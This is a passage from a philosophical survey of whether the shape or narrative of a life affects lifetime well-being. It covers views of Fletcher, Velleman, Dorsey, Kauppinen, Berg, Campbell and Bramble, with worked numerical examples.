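| End of Life, last stage at 1.5 | 62 | 53 | 53.5 |

Unlike improvementism, End of Life doesn't penalise a good beginning. Taking a unit away from Forwards Button's infancy makes his life one unit worse, so nobody has a reason to move to Underwhelming Town. Fletcher compares this to an older debate about equality. Making the better-off worse off can make people more equal, but it seems to benefit nobody. Some philosophers therefore stopped valuing equality as such and gave extra weight to benefits for the worse-off instead. End of Life similarly drops the comparison between early and late and gives extra weight to the end.

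Fletcher also thinks his view deals better with very short lives. Even when a child is born with a condition that allows only a brief life, he says, it seems better for that life to improve than to get worse. The prime of life can't explain this, because these children never reach it, and the events in their lives may be too loosely connected for narrative to explain it. On Fletcher's view, the end of a life counts for more, so it is better for that end to be good. An improvementist can explain the same judgment, so the example doesn't decide between the two views.

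Fletcher supports the view directly with cases about pain. Two vets each vaccinate dogs halfway through their lives and put them down at the end. One uses a painful vaccine, though the dogs forget the pain immediately, and kills them painlessly. The other uses a painless vaccine and kills them painfully. Fletcher thinks that an owner who has to use the same vet for both procedures should prefer the first. He makes a similar claim about two strangers in equal pain when there is only one dose of painkiller. If one is at the end of his life and the other in the middle, this is enough to break the tie in favour of the dying man.

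Many people will share these judgments, but it isn't clear that they are about lifetime well-being. An owner would rather not remember her dog's death as painful, and it is hard to keep this from influencing our judgment. Anyone who agrees with Velleman that a cow has no well-being over its life as a whole should probably say the same about a dog, and will then need another explanation for preferring the first vet. We have no attachment to either of the strangers, so that case avoids the first problem, but we may still be moved by the thought that the dying man has no more good times to come. That is a reason to pity him, but perhaps not a reason to think that his pain harms his life more.

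Fletcher's more theoretical argument is an analogy with novels. A bad ending spoils a novel in a way that an equally bad chapter in the middle doesn't. The same seems true of symphonies and films, and if endings matter more in one kind of evaluation, they are more likely to matter more in another. One might object that he confuses a good life with a good story, but Fletcher replies that we easily keep the two apart, since we enjoy tragedies without wanting to live them. The analogy also helps him answer Dorsey's point about weekends. We don't give special weight to the end of every chapter, so we needn't give it to the end of every part of a life.

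I think the analogy is weaker than he suggests. One of his examples of a ruinous ending is the discovery that it was all a dream. This ruins the novel by changing what the earlier chapters amounted to, not just by being a poor ending. A novelist also chooses where to stop and can make the ending resolve what came before. Most lives just end, often after a few days in hospital that resolve nothing. If the last hours of a life rarely do what a novel's last chapter does, it isn't obvious why they should matter as much.

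The length of the ending is a further difficulty. Fletcher thinks the end of a life may be as short as the last hours of consciousness. If an old age of sixteen years is worth 20 units, an hour of it is worth about a seven-thousandth of a unit, so an ordinary multiplier would barely change the value of the life. We would have to multiply the last hour by about 7,000 for it to count for one unit. Now suppose that Velleman's rising life ends with a wretched hour and the falling life with a comfortable one. If the last hour counts for enough to explain the original preference for the rising life, this change should reverse that preference. I think most people would still prefer the life with the good middle age and retirement. The view would do better if the end of a life were longer, say its last few years, but Fletcher is reluctant to go that far.

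Improvementism, like averaging, implies that adding a mildly good stage can make a life worse. In the table, such a stage reduces the value of Forwards Button's life from 62 to 53.5. Fletcher accepts that it can be better to die sooner at a high point than to go on at a lower but still positive level. He mentions people who would rather die fully aware than spend a few more days unresponsive, with only basic sensory pleasure. This is plausible for a few days but much less plausible for several years of quiet enjoyment. Yet if the end of a life is long enough to explain why the rising life seemed better, the view also seems to imply that those years would make a life worse.

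He does allow that the ending may be only one factor among several. That makes the view easier to believe, but then something else has to explain much of the preference for the rising life.

### Explaining the preference away

Hersch and Weltman report several explanations from the hedonist Fred Feldman on which the slope has no value. He first argues that if the Buttons notice the direction of their lives, they may be pleased or displeased about it, and then that feeling matters, not the slope. If they don't notice, it is implausible that the slope made any difference to how their lives went. This argument leaves out someone who notices and cares but whose well-being at each moment is the same as it would otherwise have been, perhaps because other pleasures were smaller. Feldman would say that this person's life is no better either, but he has to assume hedonism to say so.

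Feldman thinks the slope may seem to matter because people make one of two mistakes. They may confuse the pleasure of contemplating a rising life with the pleasure of living it. Or they may confuse how good it is for the world to contain such a life with how good the life is for the person, although a life can make the world better without being better for the person who lives it. He also allows that an improving life may be a worthier thing to take pleasure in, so that pleasure in it is worth more than an equal amount of other pleasure. Even then, the slope isn't good in itself, because a person who took no pleasure in it would get nothing from it.

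Hersch and Weltman describe three things that often accompany a rise in well-being and really are good, so on their own explanation nobody needs to be confused.

1. It is good to have the better of one's possible futures. At every point in his life, Backwards Button would be better off with good things ahead of him. But a life that falls and then recovers gives him this too, and its shape is a V.
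2. It is good to have the bad things behind us. Here people treat the past like the price of a theatre ticket they have already paid for, although many philosophers doubt that we should care less about past pains, as a later section explains.
3. It is good to have as good a life as we can get. After two stages Backwards Button has 35 units. If he could then change places and live Forwards Button's last three stages, he would end with 80. If Forwards Button made the opposite switch, he would end with 24. So it always makes sense to want the rising path from now on, but only because it contains more good.

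They also reply to Glasgow's point that losses are bad. Missing out is bad too, they argue, and Forwards Button misses out early in his life on everything that Backwards Button later loses, so the two have equal cause for regret. But comparing totals is not enough to refute Glasgow's claim that losing something differs from never having had it. A man who loses his sight may reasonably feel that he has suffered something that a man blind from birth has not, even though the first man has seen more.

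In their more persuasive example, a genie offers to change the past so that five years of suffering become five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse on the ground that accepting would flatten the slope of your life. This shows that people care more about well-being than about slope, but not that they don't care about slope at all. An improvementist with a modest g can accept that.

The three substitutes explain well why someone in the middle of a life would want it to rise, but they explain less well why anyone should prefer the rising life once both are over and neither Button has anything ahead of him. Hersch and Weltman reply by imagining that someone tells you the story of Button's life but can't remember which Button it was. If you hear that he mostly succeeded at what he tried, had fulfilling relationships and was satisfied with his accomplishments, you can say with some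 confidence that his life was good. They are right, but being able to judge roughly how good a life was without knowing the order doesn't mean that learning the order would change nothing. Many people would still want to know which Button it was, and some would change their judgment when they found out. To explain that, Hersch and Weltman have to say that these people are still imagining themselves in the middle of his life, looking forward.

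## Whether the story behind the changes is what matters

Suppose a politician spends years on the losing side before his life improves, either because he wins an election or because he wins the lottery and retires young. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman uses these two endings to argue that people care about more than the improvement itself. Both can make the man equally well off from one moment to the next. But the election victory is a reward he has earned, and it shows that his years of work were worthwhile. If he wins the lottery instead, that work was unnecessary.

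If both versions of the politician's life have Forwards Button's numbers, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the simple sum gives each of them 52, improvementism gives each 61 and End of Life gives each 62. If the elected politician has the better life, all three views are incomplete.

Velleman makes the same point about marriage. In one life, your first marriage is unhappy for ten years and ends in divorce, and you immediately remarry and are happy. In the other, the ten bad years lead to a happy marriage with the same person. You are equally well off at each moment in both lives, but in the first life you regard the bad decade as a dead loss, and in the second as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman thinks you could reasonably wish that your first marriage had worked out, even if it would have been no better day to day than your second.

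A desire theorist might explain this by saying that the divorce leaves your desire to be happy with your first spouse unfulfilled. Velleman responds by supposing that throughout the ten years you also longed, just as strongly, to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on that desire. Each ending now fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the ending that redeems your efforts. The desire theorist could reply that people who struggle for something usually also want the struggle not to be in vain, so the endings still aren't equal. Velleman would then have to remove that desire from the example, and it is less clear what we should think of someone who didn't mind wasting ten years.

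Velleman's most instructive example is about learning from a misfortune. If a life's value were a sum, a lesson learned from a personal tragedy would add no more to it than an equally valuable lesson learned elsewhere. Someone whose friends urged her to learn from her tragedy could sensibly answer that she would rather read a book. The point of learning from a misfortune seems to be to make it useful, but the usefulness of a means doesn't add to the value of the end. If it did, we should pursue all our goals by the most roundabout route. Velleman concludes that learning from the misfortune redeems it by changing its meaning in the story of the person's life, whereas learning from a book would only offset the loss.

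### A good that no weighting can compute

Velleman calls the value of a life a strongly irreducible second-order good, where a second-order good is one that consists in a fact about other goods. Most second-order goods add no further benefit. If you have a pleasant day, it is also good that you had something good, but this doesn't make you any better off. If it did, that benefit would produce another in turn, and a single pleasant day would make you infinitely well off.

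Some second-order goods may add value of their own. Many people think, for example, that a just distribution of benefits is valuable over and above the benefits themselves. If justice depends only on the proportions between people's shares, we can still calculate its value from the sizes of the shares. Velleman calls a second-order good strongly irreducible when we can't calculate its value from the amounts of the goods it involves. Justice would be strongly irreducible if it depended on what people deserved, because we can't work that out from the sizes of their shares.

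Slote's weights and the improvementist's bonus resemble the first kind of justice, because they depend only on the amounts of momentary well-being and their order. Velleman thinks the value of a life is like the second kind. Any formula that uses only the sequence 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 must assign the same value to the elected politician's life and the lottery winner's. So if one of them has the better life, no such formula can be correct. The argument is valid, but a formula that also took account of how events were connected could still work.

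Velleman also uses irreducibility to support his claim that some turns of events may be too bad for any earlier happiness to offset. The claim doesn't follow directly. Even if we can't compute the value of a good story from momentary well-being, a person might be willing to give up some of one for the other, just as people accept some injustice for greater prosperity.

His account explains well why middle age seems to matter so much. Almost any childhood could be the beginning of a good life, but by fifty a person has a particular story, and there may be only a few good ways to continue it. So she has to take more care over those years, even though they are worth no more than others. He applies the same reasoning to death. Depending on which makes the better ending, someone with a few good months left may reasonably prefer to die now, and someone who faces only hardship may reasonably want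 to go on.

### A rising slope as a sign

Dorsey agrees with Velleman that a rising slope has no value of its own. On what he calls the Relational View, it is a sign that the events of a life stand in valuable relations to one another. He proposes that events are related in this way when they belong to long-term projects that succeed. A slope is an imperfect sign of this because projects have their high points at different ages. Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, won the World Series in his seventies, while John Riggins, an American football player, reached what Dorsey takes to be his peak at thirty-three. Dorsey sees no reason to favour McKeon's life merely because it rose, since each man succeeded at his project.

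The Relational View also explains Dorsey's two verdicts against improvementism. Whether a hangover spoils the start or the end of a weekend doesn't affect anyone's long-term projects, so a weekend that improves is no better than one that gets worse. Someone might object that only whole lives have a valuable shape, but Dorsey replies that we can imagine people whose whole lives last from Friday to Sunday. The two people wired to a computer for pleasure have no projects, so their lives are equally good whether the pleasure rises or falls.

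Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, turns this case into one about an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfect illusion of a life. This changes the test, because Dorsey's subjects feel bare pleasure and have no story at all, whereas someone in an experience machine could seem to herself to struggle and then succeed. Kauppinen thinks an illusion of an improving life is as good as an illusion of a declining one, because neither user really achieves anything. That is harder to accept than Dorsey's verdict, and it also requires the claim that only real connections between events count.

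Another test compares a falling life that has the better story with a rising life that has the worse one. Kauppinen's *Meaningfulness and Time* describes four people. James, a night janitor, finds ten million dollars after two drug dealers shoot each other, and spends the next decade in Manhattan nightclubs. Harry starts out rich and idle and ends as a night janitor. Maria works her way from a poor family to a scientific breakthrough and a professorship. Joan, a doctor from a privileged family, founds a clinic for the poor in Africa, sees soldiers destroy it, and ends up in a dull, badly paid job. Kauppinen stipulates that Maria's and James's lives rise in the same way, and that Joan's and Harry's fall in the same way. He ranks Maria's life first, followed by Joan's, James's and Harry's.

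The crucial judgment is that Joan's life was better than James's. We surely admire her more, but that isn't the same as thinking her life went better for her. Kauppinen asks us to ignore the benefits to other people and consider which life it would be better to have lived, but admiration may influence that answer too. A parent choosing for a child might well hesitate to pick Joan's life. The comparison between Maria and James is more persuasive, though even there we have to set aside the fact that curing diseases is more admirable than going to nightclubs.

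Elizabeth Harman suggested to Kauppinen a case that points the other way. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither does anything to cause the change, yet it still seems better to be the first man. Kauppinen speculates that people who identify with a group share in its story. But the first life seems better even if the man took no interest in the movement that freed him, so perhaps improvement has some value without a story.

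### The Narrative Calculus

Velleman gives examples of good stories but no general account of what makes a story good for the person who lives it. Kauppinen tries to supply one. He thinks that stories are about agents who pursue goals over time, so he assigns a narrative value to each event that helps or hinders a goal:

NV(e) = C × V × D

C is how much the event contributes to the person's goals, including goals she adopts only later, and it is negative if the event sets her back. V is how valuable the goals are, apart from their place in the story, so a successful career of counting blades of grass scores badly. D is how much she deserves success for exercising her abilities as an agent, such as intelligence and self-control. The narrative value of a whole life is the sum of the values of its events. Unlike the simple sum of moments, this total depends on connections between different times,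 because we can't tell how much an event contributed until we know what came of it.

Suppose Forwards Button spends his young adulthood and middle age founding a school worth 10 units. His training contributes 0.3 of the success, his years of fundraising and management 0.5, and a stranger's bequest 0.2. He deserves success to degree 0.8.

| Event | C | V | D | Narrative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
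| Training | 0.3 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fundraising and management | 0.5 | 10 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| The bequest | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 8.0 |

If we measure narrative value in the same units as the rest of Button's well-being, his life is worth 60 instead of 52. The bequest counts for more because of how hard he worked. In Kauppinen's own example, the rain that saves two farmers' rice crops means more to the one who worked hard in the paddy. If Button had done nothing and paid for the school with a lottery win, C would be 1 but D might be only 0.1, and his life would be worth 53.

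Suppose that a fire ends the project and nothing comes of his work. The work then scores 0, and if the fire counts as a setback of −0.5, it scores −4. His life is then worth 48, while a man with the same five stages who never tried anything still has 52. Kauppinen accepts that failure is worse for people who deserved to succeed, which is plausible. It is less plausible that the idle man had the better life, and this fits poorly with Kauppinen's ranking of Joan above James. He could say that Joan's clinic did some good before the soldiers came, but Button's school never opened.

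Kauppinen admits that there is no algorithm for fixing the three quantities, and offers the calculus as a rough guide for comparing options. He also thinks it probably omits some factors, such as how central a goal is to the person's life. The hardest quantity to fix is C, which we might measure by how much an event raises the chance of success. If the school had a 40 per cent chance of success before the bequest, and the bequest made success certain, the bequest would get 0.6 of the credit, although Button's twenty years of work seem to have mattered more. Kauppinen doubts this measure and relies instead on an intuitive idea of promoting a goal.

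It is also unclear whether the contributions should add up to 1. Button needed the training, the fundraising and the bequest, so we might give each of them full credit. His total would then be 24, and a plan with six indispensable steps would score 48. Velleman warned against rewarding roundabout methods in this way. But if the contributions must add up to 1, the calculus can't easily explain why it is better to learn from a misfortune. Suppose that Button learned to manage money from an earlier bankruptcy, and that this lesson contributed 0.3. If he had learned it from a book, the book would also have contributed 0.3, and the total would be the same. Kauppinen could reply that Button deserves his success more if he went bankrupt first, since Kauppinen allows that someone who has failed at everything and finally succeeds as a cook may deserve it more for his earlier efforts. But then D would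 explain the difference that redemption was supposed to explain.

### Sacrifices and sunk costs

Douglas Portmore thinks redemption is itself valuable. On his Not-for-Naught view, as Kauppinen reports it, a person is better off if her past sacrifices turn out not to have been wasted. Portmore imagines two men, Fred and Greg, who train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred loves solitary practice, while Greg would rather be with his family. Portmore thinks a medal would be worth more to Greg because he gave up more for it. Kauppinen agrees, but his reason is that Greg needed more willpower and so deserves the medal more.

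Views of this kind seem to recommend counting sunk costs, meaning costs we can't recover whatever we do. Economists say that this is a mistake. Someone who sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive loses the evening as well as the money. Kauppinen thinks that a woman who has studied philosophy for twelve years may reasonably choose to be a philosopher even if she would be somewhat happier as a lifeguard, because otherwise the twelve years would be wasted. This looks like the same reasoning as the theatregoer's.

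In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020), Kauppinen agrees that it is irrational to care about sunk costs, but denies that all past investments are sunk. She can't get the twelve years back, but she can still affect what they contributed to her life as an agent who pursues goals over time. If that contribution is good for her, she gains something by choosing philosophy. This answers the charge of inconsistency only for those who already think such contributions matter. A hedonist will say that the years are over and that calling them worthwhile gives her nothing to enjoy.

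Ben Bradley raises a related objection in *Narrativity, Freedom, and Redeeming the Past* (2011), which Kauppinen answers with the example of a married man called Don. Suppose staying with his wife would give Don 20 more units of well-being and leaving her would give him 23, but staying would also make their early struggles worth 5 more. His life as a whole would be 2 units better if he stayed, and his future 3 units better if he left. Bradley asks, "Why not care only about one's future well-being?" It would be odd to call someone imprudent for choosing the best future available to him. If the past and the future both count, staying and leaving both seem prudent, unless we can say how to weigh the past against the future.

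Kauppinen replies that people may decide, within limits, how much weight to give their lives as a whole. The more closely someone's memories, intentions and character link her to her earlier self, the more weight she must give her past. Bradley objects that the right choice could then change merely because time had passed. At the start of the marriage all of Don's life is still to come, so he should plan to stay, but twenty years later he should leave, although he has learned nothing new. Kauppinen accepts this, and adds that the young Don would be prudent to make sure he never meets the other woman.

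Kauppinen's story of "Martin Luther Bling" may make some people more willing to agree that the past counts. Bling's life is the same as Martin Luther King's until 1966, when he sells his name to advertisers, opens a civil rights theme park with segregated facilities, and goes on to have three fairly happy years. Kauppinen thinks this life is worse for Bling than King's was for King, even though it ends better. That may be right, but Bling also betrays a great cause, and we can't easily set aside our disgust at that when we judge how good his life was for him.

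### Growth and self-realization

We might accept many of these judgments without appealing to stories. On a self-realization view, a life goes well when a person develops and uses her capacities, and badly when poverty, illness or oppression stunts them. The order of events matters because development takes time. A politician who wins an election has used abilities that a lottery winner leaves unused, and a couple who repair their marriage have probably become better at being married. On a closely related view, a rising life seems better because the person living it is usually growing.

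These views have more trouble with the comparison between learning from a misfortune and learning from a book. If the reader learns exactly as much as the sufferer, and uses it equally well, both have grown by the same amount. Someone who thinks the sufferer's life is still better needs Velleman's explanation, or something like it.

Development may have the advantage at the beginning of life, though. Fletcher argued that the lives of children who die very young can get better or worse although the events in them are hardly connected enough to make a story. An infant can't yet have a long-term project, but it does develop. Kauppinen says that for a dog, an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyous adulthood is no better than the reverse, and his reasoning seems to commit him to the same view of infants. Anyone who thinks it is better for a baby's few months to improve than to worsen therefore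 needs another explanation. Development provides one only if the baby is learning or growing stronger, not if its pain is simply easing.

### Whether aiming at a good story makes life worse

In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, Berg argues that the features of good stories are poor guides to living. One of her examples is Michael, a new science teacher deciding how to spend his free time. He can tutor or work in a soup kitchen, read about bioethics or graphic novels, and join a chemistry group or a kickball team. In each case the first option fits better with the rest of his life. If he wants his life to have a consistent theme, he will choose that option every time and end up with a narrow life that nobody would have recommended at the outset.

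Another of her characters, Tasha, joins a bowling league for fun and becomes so good that a coach invites her to turn professional. Accepting would complete the story of her hard work, but she would have to leave her job and her friends, and bowling might stop being fun. Berg doesn't claim that Tasha should refuse, only that the story leaves out the benefits of refusing and that it is sometimes fine to leave a sacrifice unredeemed. If narrativists reply that bowling for fun is also a goal, Berg thinks they face a dilemma, which she adapts from John Christman's criticism of narrative theories of personal identity. If "goal" has its usual meaning, narrativism misjudges many good lives, but if any enjoyable activity counts as a goal, narrativism adds nothing to hedonism.

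Berg ends by comparing three lives. Andy rises from docker to president of a national union and helps pass a new workers' rights law. Becca is a tailor who turns down chances to expand her business so that she can draw, dance and do magic tricks for her nephews. Crystal has been a social worker, a barista and a car salesperson, and wants to try everything once. Andy's life makes by far the best story, but Berg thinks it would be wrong to say that Becca and Crystal should want to trade their lives for one like his, which lacks adventure, novelty and spontaneity.

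In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen concedes that people shouldn't set out to live a great story. But what makes a life good need not be what we think about when we make decisions. A hedonist can hold that only pleasure is good and still advise against always pursuing it. Kauppinen advises giving weight to existing commitments, taking care before abandoning them, and looking for new projects that complement them. For example, if Michael decides to tutor, perhaps he should also play kickball.

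The advice rests on three principles. Other things being equal, it is better if earlier efforts help bring about later success, better not to defeat the purpose of what one has already done, and better to have several worthwhile projects that support one another than only one. Kauppinen uses the third to answer the objection that good stories are narrow. For example, a soldier who becomes a teacher because of what he saw in the war has two careers that form one story.

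Kauppinen also objects that Berg's lives differ in too many ways to show whether connections matter, so he compares two versions of Crystal with the same jobs and interests. What Scattered Crystal learned as a social worker makes no difference to her work in the café, and by the time she takes up art history she has forgotten her philosophy. Coherent Crystal understands her customers better because she was a social worker, and philosophy helps her understand paintings. To keep the comparison fair, Kauppinen supposes that Scattered Crystal has enough extra talent to do each job just as well. He still thinks Coherent Crystal is better off.

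This is a much fairer test than comparing Andy with Crystal, but it is hard to keep the two women equal in everything else. Scattered Crystal forgets whatever she stops doing, which sounds like a misfortune in itself, and Coherent Crystal has insights about art that Scattered Crystal must somehow get from talent alone. Berg could also repeat her dilemma. If being a kinder barista because one used to be a social worker is enough to connect the parts of a life, then the original Crystal probably has a fairly good story already. Kauppinen agrees, and adds that even Scattered Crystal's life might not be clearly worse than Andy's if it had enough adventure in it. His view then no longer counts against the lives Berg wanted to protect, but it also gives much less guidance about which of two ordinary lives is better.

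## Whether every benefit can be dated to a moment

Suppose a woman starts trying to found a school at thirty, and it opens when she is sixty. If the school's success makes her life better for her, when did it make her better off? It might have done so at sixty, when the school opened, at thirty, when she began to want it, or throughout the years of work in between. It might also have made her life better without making her better off at any particular time. On the additive view, the benefit must have a date, because a life's value is the sum of the well-being at each moment in it, and an undated benefit would not be counted.

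### The timing of desire satisfaction

Desire theorists face this problem because people often want things long before they get them. They can date the benefit to the time of the desire, to the time when the desired thing occurs, or only to times when the two overlap, a view called concurrentism. The table applies these options to the founder's wish for her school to open, and to two less happy versions of her story.

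| When the benefit comes | She wants it until it opens | She loses interest at 45 | She dies at 55, and it opens five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the desire | From 30 to 60 | From 30 to 45 | From 30 to 55 |
| At the time of its object | At 60 | At 60, though she no longer cares | After her death |
| Only when they overlap | At 60 | Never | Never |

Suppose a woman of forty wants a school to open, and it opens when she is sixty. If the benefit comes at the time of the desire, the opening retroactively makes her better off at forty. Velleman points out in *Well-Being and Time* that this needn't involve backward causation. If she had promised at thirty that the school would open, its failure to open would have made her promise false without changing anything she did at thirty. He still finds retroactive benefits very hard to believe in. We don't think that someone who died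 in the middle of ambitious work had been doing worse and worse towards the end just because they kept forming hopes that their death would leave unfulfilled. Nor do we think that a deprived childhood wasn't so bad after all because the child's hopes came true decades later.

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble quotes with approval Bradley's example of a pianist who gives up a great deal in September to practise for a concert at the end of the month. The concert is a triumph. If the triumph made her well off while she was practising, it is hard to see what she sacrificed.

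Retroactive benefits also seem to give people strange reasons. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty he no longer wants to, and it seems absurd that he should ride it for the sake of the boy he was. Dorsey replies, in a passage that Bramble quotes, that nearly all such desires are conditional on the person continuing to have them. The boy wants the ride only if he will still want it at fifty, so skipping it doesn't frustrate his desire. Dorsey thinks that if the desire were unconditional, a father who arranged for the future ride would make his six-year-old son better off. This example is appealing partly because the father is acting for a child who is still six. It is much harder to believe that the fifty-year-old has a self-interested reason to ride.

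Dating the benefit to the time of the object has its own problems. It implies that the man benefits at fifty from a ride he doesn't want, and that the founder who dies at fifty-five benefits from a school that opens after her death. As Dorsey has noted, it doesn't even rule out retroactive benefits, because people come to value things in their past. If a man of seventy begins to treasure a childhood friendship that he didn't value at the time, this option implies that his new attitude made him better off as a child.

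Concurrentism avoids all these results, but its implications for long projects are harsh. A founder who loses interest a month before the opening, or dies the day before it, gets nothing from the success of thirty years' work.

Velleman prefers to say that some losses do not occur at any particular time. In his example, your first marriage fails, and your second is just as happy as the first could have been. Nothing can now change how well off you were during the first marriage. Giving up your first hopes may still make your life worse without making any moment of it worse.

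### The Heisman Trophy

Dorsey thinks that we can explain such judgments and keep the additive view. Velleman assumes that how well off someone is at a moment can't depend on how that moment is linked to others, so he assigns the value of those links to the life as a whole. Dorsey sees no reason to grant this. He imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and wins the Heisman Trophy, an annual award for the outstanding player in American college football. That moment is good for him, but surely not as good as it would be for a player who had trained for years. If so, the moment of winning already includes the value of rewarded effort, and we can still measure how well a life goes by adding up its moments.

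He also thinks that little depends on where we put this value. Suppose that the politician who wins his election and the one who wins the lottery each have 52 units before we consider how their good fortune came about, and that an earned victory is worth 3 more. Velleman would credit the 3 units to the elected politician's life, and Dorsey would credit them to its moments. Either way his life comes out ahead by 3. (Velleman doubts that we can put a number on a good story, but Dorsey's point is about the ranking.)

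Brown replies that the trophy example shows at most that links between events can affect the value of a moment. The additive view implies that the value of a life depends entirely on the value of its moments, so its defender must also claim that these links affect a life's value only through its moments. Dorsey could argue that this claim makes for a simpler theory or avoids counting the same value twice. But he would then need later events to affect the value of earlier moments. If eventual success makes up for some of the badness of an early hardship, and only moments count, the success may have to make the hard years themselves better.

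Brown imagines an athlete who trains for years and wins the trophy, but becomes so insufferable about it that he loses all his friends at a party a year later. Dorsey would have to accept that the athlete may have been much worse off on the night of the award than anyone thought.

Dorsey believes in retroactive benefits but denies that his argument depends on them. On his account, a trophy benefits its winner when he wins it, and later events don't benefit or harm him at that earlier time but only help determine how much the trophy is worth. He accepts that O. J. Simpson's Heisman win was worth less to Simpson at the time because of his later disgrace. This distinction doesn't remove the difficulty, because how well off Simpson was as a young man still depends on what happened to him in his forties, which Velleman found so hard to believe.

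An additive theorist might do better to assign the value of a link between two events to the later one, much as Hersch and Weltman do with their retrospective component. At sixty the founder would gain more than someone who was simply handed a school, and her years of struggle would be no less hard. If the project failed, she would be worse off when it failed. This works as long as the later event happens during her life. If she dies at fifty-five and nobody finishes the school, her work comes to nothing, but she cannot be worse off because of it at any time after her death.

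Brown's other objection starts from his point that the puzzle disappears if counting the links between events gives the Buttons different totals. If their 52 units already include the links, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good and that the judgment that made people take the shape of a life seriously was mistaken.

Dorsey could say that the lives have equal totals only before we adjust them for these links. Prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to benefits for the worse off, do something similar when comparing two populations with the same total well-being. Brown answers that this description of the example presupposes Dorsey's view and so can't support it. He adds that if people naturally include such links when they judge a moment, as Dorsey claims they do with the trophy, their preference for the rising life was never a response to unadjusted totals. The second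 objection is a good one, but the first is less convincing, because Velleman asks us to assess each moment apart from the others, which we can do without deciding where the value of the links belongs.

### Goods that benefit a person at no particular time

If we can't date a benefit to any moment, we may have to accept what Stephen Campbell calls non-synchronic prudential values, which are good or bad for a person, but not at any particular time. The shape of a life seems a natural example. Forwards Button's life hadn't yet improved when he was an infant, and it would be odd if its shape benefited him only in old age.

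In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell argues that the "shape" of a life can mean two things, and that neither gives us a reason to believe in undated goods. It can mean the curve of a person's first-order well-being, which is how well off she is at each time before we count any benefit from facts about her other benefits, such as their order. He thinks this kind of shape can be good for her at particular moments, so the benefit has a date. It can also mean the curve of her well-being once those further benefits are counted, and he thinks this kind of shape can't be good for anyone.

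Suppose that the shape of Forwards Button's life makes his old age better. The well-being curve that is supposed to benefit him either already includes this benefit or doesn't. If it does, the curve has helped to produce itself. If it doesn't, we have to add the benefit, which changes the curve, which changes the benefit, and so on.

The second possibility can still give a definite answer, at least when the bonus is small and only one stage receives it. Suppose middle age was worth 15 and old age is worth 20 before any bonus, and old age gets a bonus of a fifth of its improvement on middle age. The first bonus raises old age to 21. The improvement is now 6 rather than 5, so the bonus becomes 1.2, and further corrections take old age to 21.24 and eventually to 21.25, where it settles. It may still seem strange that how well off a person is should depend partly on how well off she is.

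Campbell agrees with Jennifer Hawkins that undated goods are very odd and that we should accept them only as a last resort. It is hard to know how to feel about a harm that does not make you worse off at any time, unless you suspect it is a sign of one that does. He avoids such goods by accepting Dorsey's view that a moment's meaning in the rest of a life can affect how well off a person is at that moment. But if that meaning can come from later events, he has the same problem as Dorsey with the insufferable athlete. Undated goods may also be less odd than they sound. A walk can be ten miles long without being ten miles long at any point on the route, and Velleman seems to think of the goodness of a life in much the same way.

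### Doing without well-being at a time

Bramble goes further than Velleman and denies that anyone is ever well or badly off at a time. His first argument begins with a car that is "doing well" after a service. He thinks this is only a manner of speaking, because the car's condition doesn't matter in itself or give anyone a reason to act. Real well-being matters in both ways, and he argues that only lifetime well-being does. A parent looking at a newborn in her crib wants her to have the best possible life. The parent wants her to have a happy childhood only because it will make her life better, and has no second reason based on what is good for her as a child. If well-being at each time also mattered in itself, an eighty-year life would contain an extra good or bad for each of its roughly 2.5 billion seconds, and more for every longer stretch.

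These examples count against Velleman, who thinks that people have separate interests in good moments and in a good life. They don't count against the additive view, on which the good of a happy childhood is part of the good of the life and is counted only once. Bramble replies that even if lives necessarily got their value from moments, that claim could have been false, and then well-being at a time might not have mattered. But if the claim is necessarily true, it is hard to see how it could have been false.

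Bramble also asks how we should feel about a misfortune that later events redeem so completely that it doesn't make the life any worse. He thinks we shouldn't dread it at all. Yet someone facing a week of agony would surely dread it, even if she was sure she would redeem it later. Bramble could insist that agony always makes a life worse, but then agony isn't an example of a fully redeemed misfortune.

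His second argument is that nobody has a credible theory of what well-being at a moment consists in. Even hedonists have trouble giving one, because a pleasure takes time, so their moments must last longer than an instant. Suppose a moment lasts one second and a life lasts a minute. If the life consists of sixty moments laid end to end, a one-second pleasure that straddles two of them falls wholly within neither, and we fail to count it. If a new moment starts at every instant, there are infinitely many moments, and we may count the same pleasure infinitely often. A hedonist could reply that momentary well-being is like speed. A car has a speed at an instant even though it covers no distance in that instant, and we can calculate how far it travels from its speed at each instant without counting any stretch twice.

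Theories that count knowledge or achievement as benefits face a different problem. Bramble imagines that everything now on Earth pops into existence for a single moment and vanishes. Nobody would know anything or have achieved anything, because both require a past. He concludes that if a person's well-being at a moment depends only on that moment, these theories imply that hardly anyone is ever well off at a moment. He thinks desire theories have the same result, because people largely want things like knowledge and achievement for themselves.

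The argument depends on the claim that nothing outside a moment can affect how well off someone is then. Bramble supports this with the examples of the deprived childhood, the roller coaster and the pianist, but in each the problem comes from letting a later event affect how well off someone was earlier, so they give us no reason to think that past events can't affect present well-being. A woman may be better off today because she knows French, which she learned years ago, even if nothing in her future affects her well-being now.

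Bradley's main complaint is that people constantly talk about good and bad times, and much of what they say is literally true. In 1980, Ronald Reagan asked American voters whether they were better off than they had been four years earlier, and Bradley thinks a theory that covers only whole lives can't answer that question. In *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* (2021), he makes the same point about lives that start badly and get better. Bramble responds by reinterpreting such talk. Someone who calls her college years the best of her life may mean that what happened then contributed more to her lifetime well-being than what happened at other times.

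This makes sense of most of what people say, but it also brings his view close to Bradley's. If the events of each year contribute a certain amount to a life, we can compare one year's contribution with another's, so Reagan's question has an answer. They would still disagree about whether a good year matters in its own right.

### Death, people and cows

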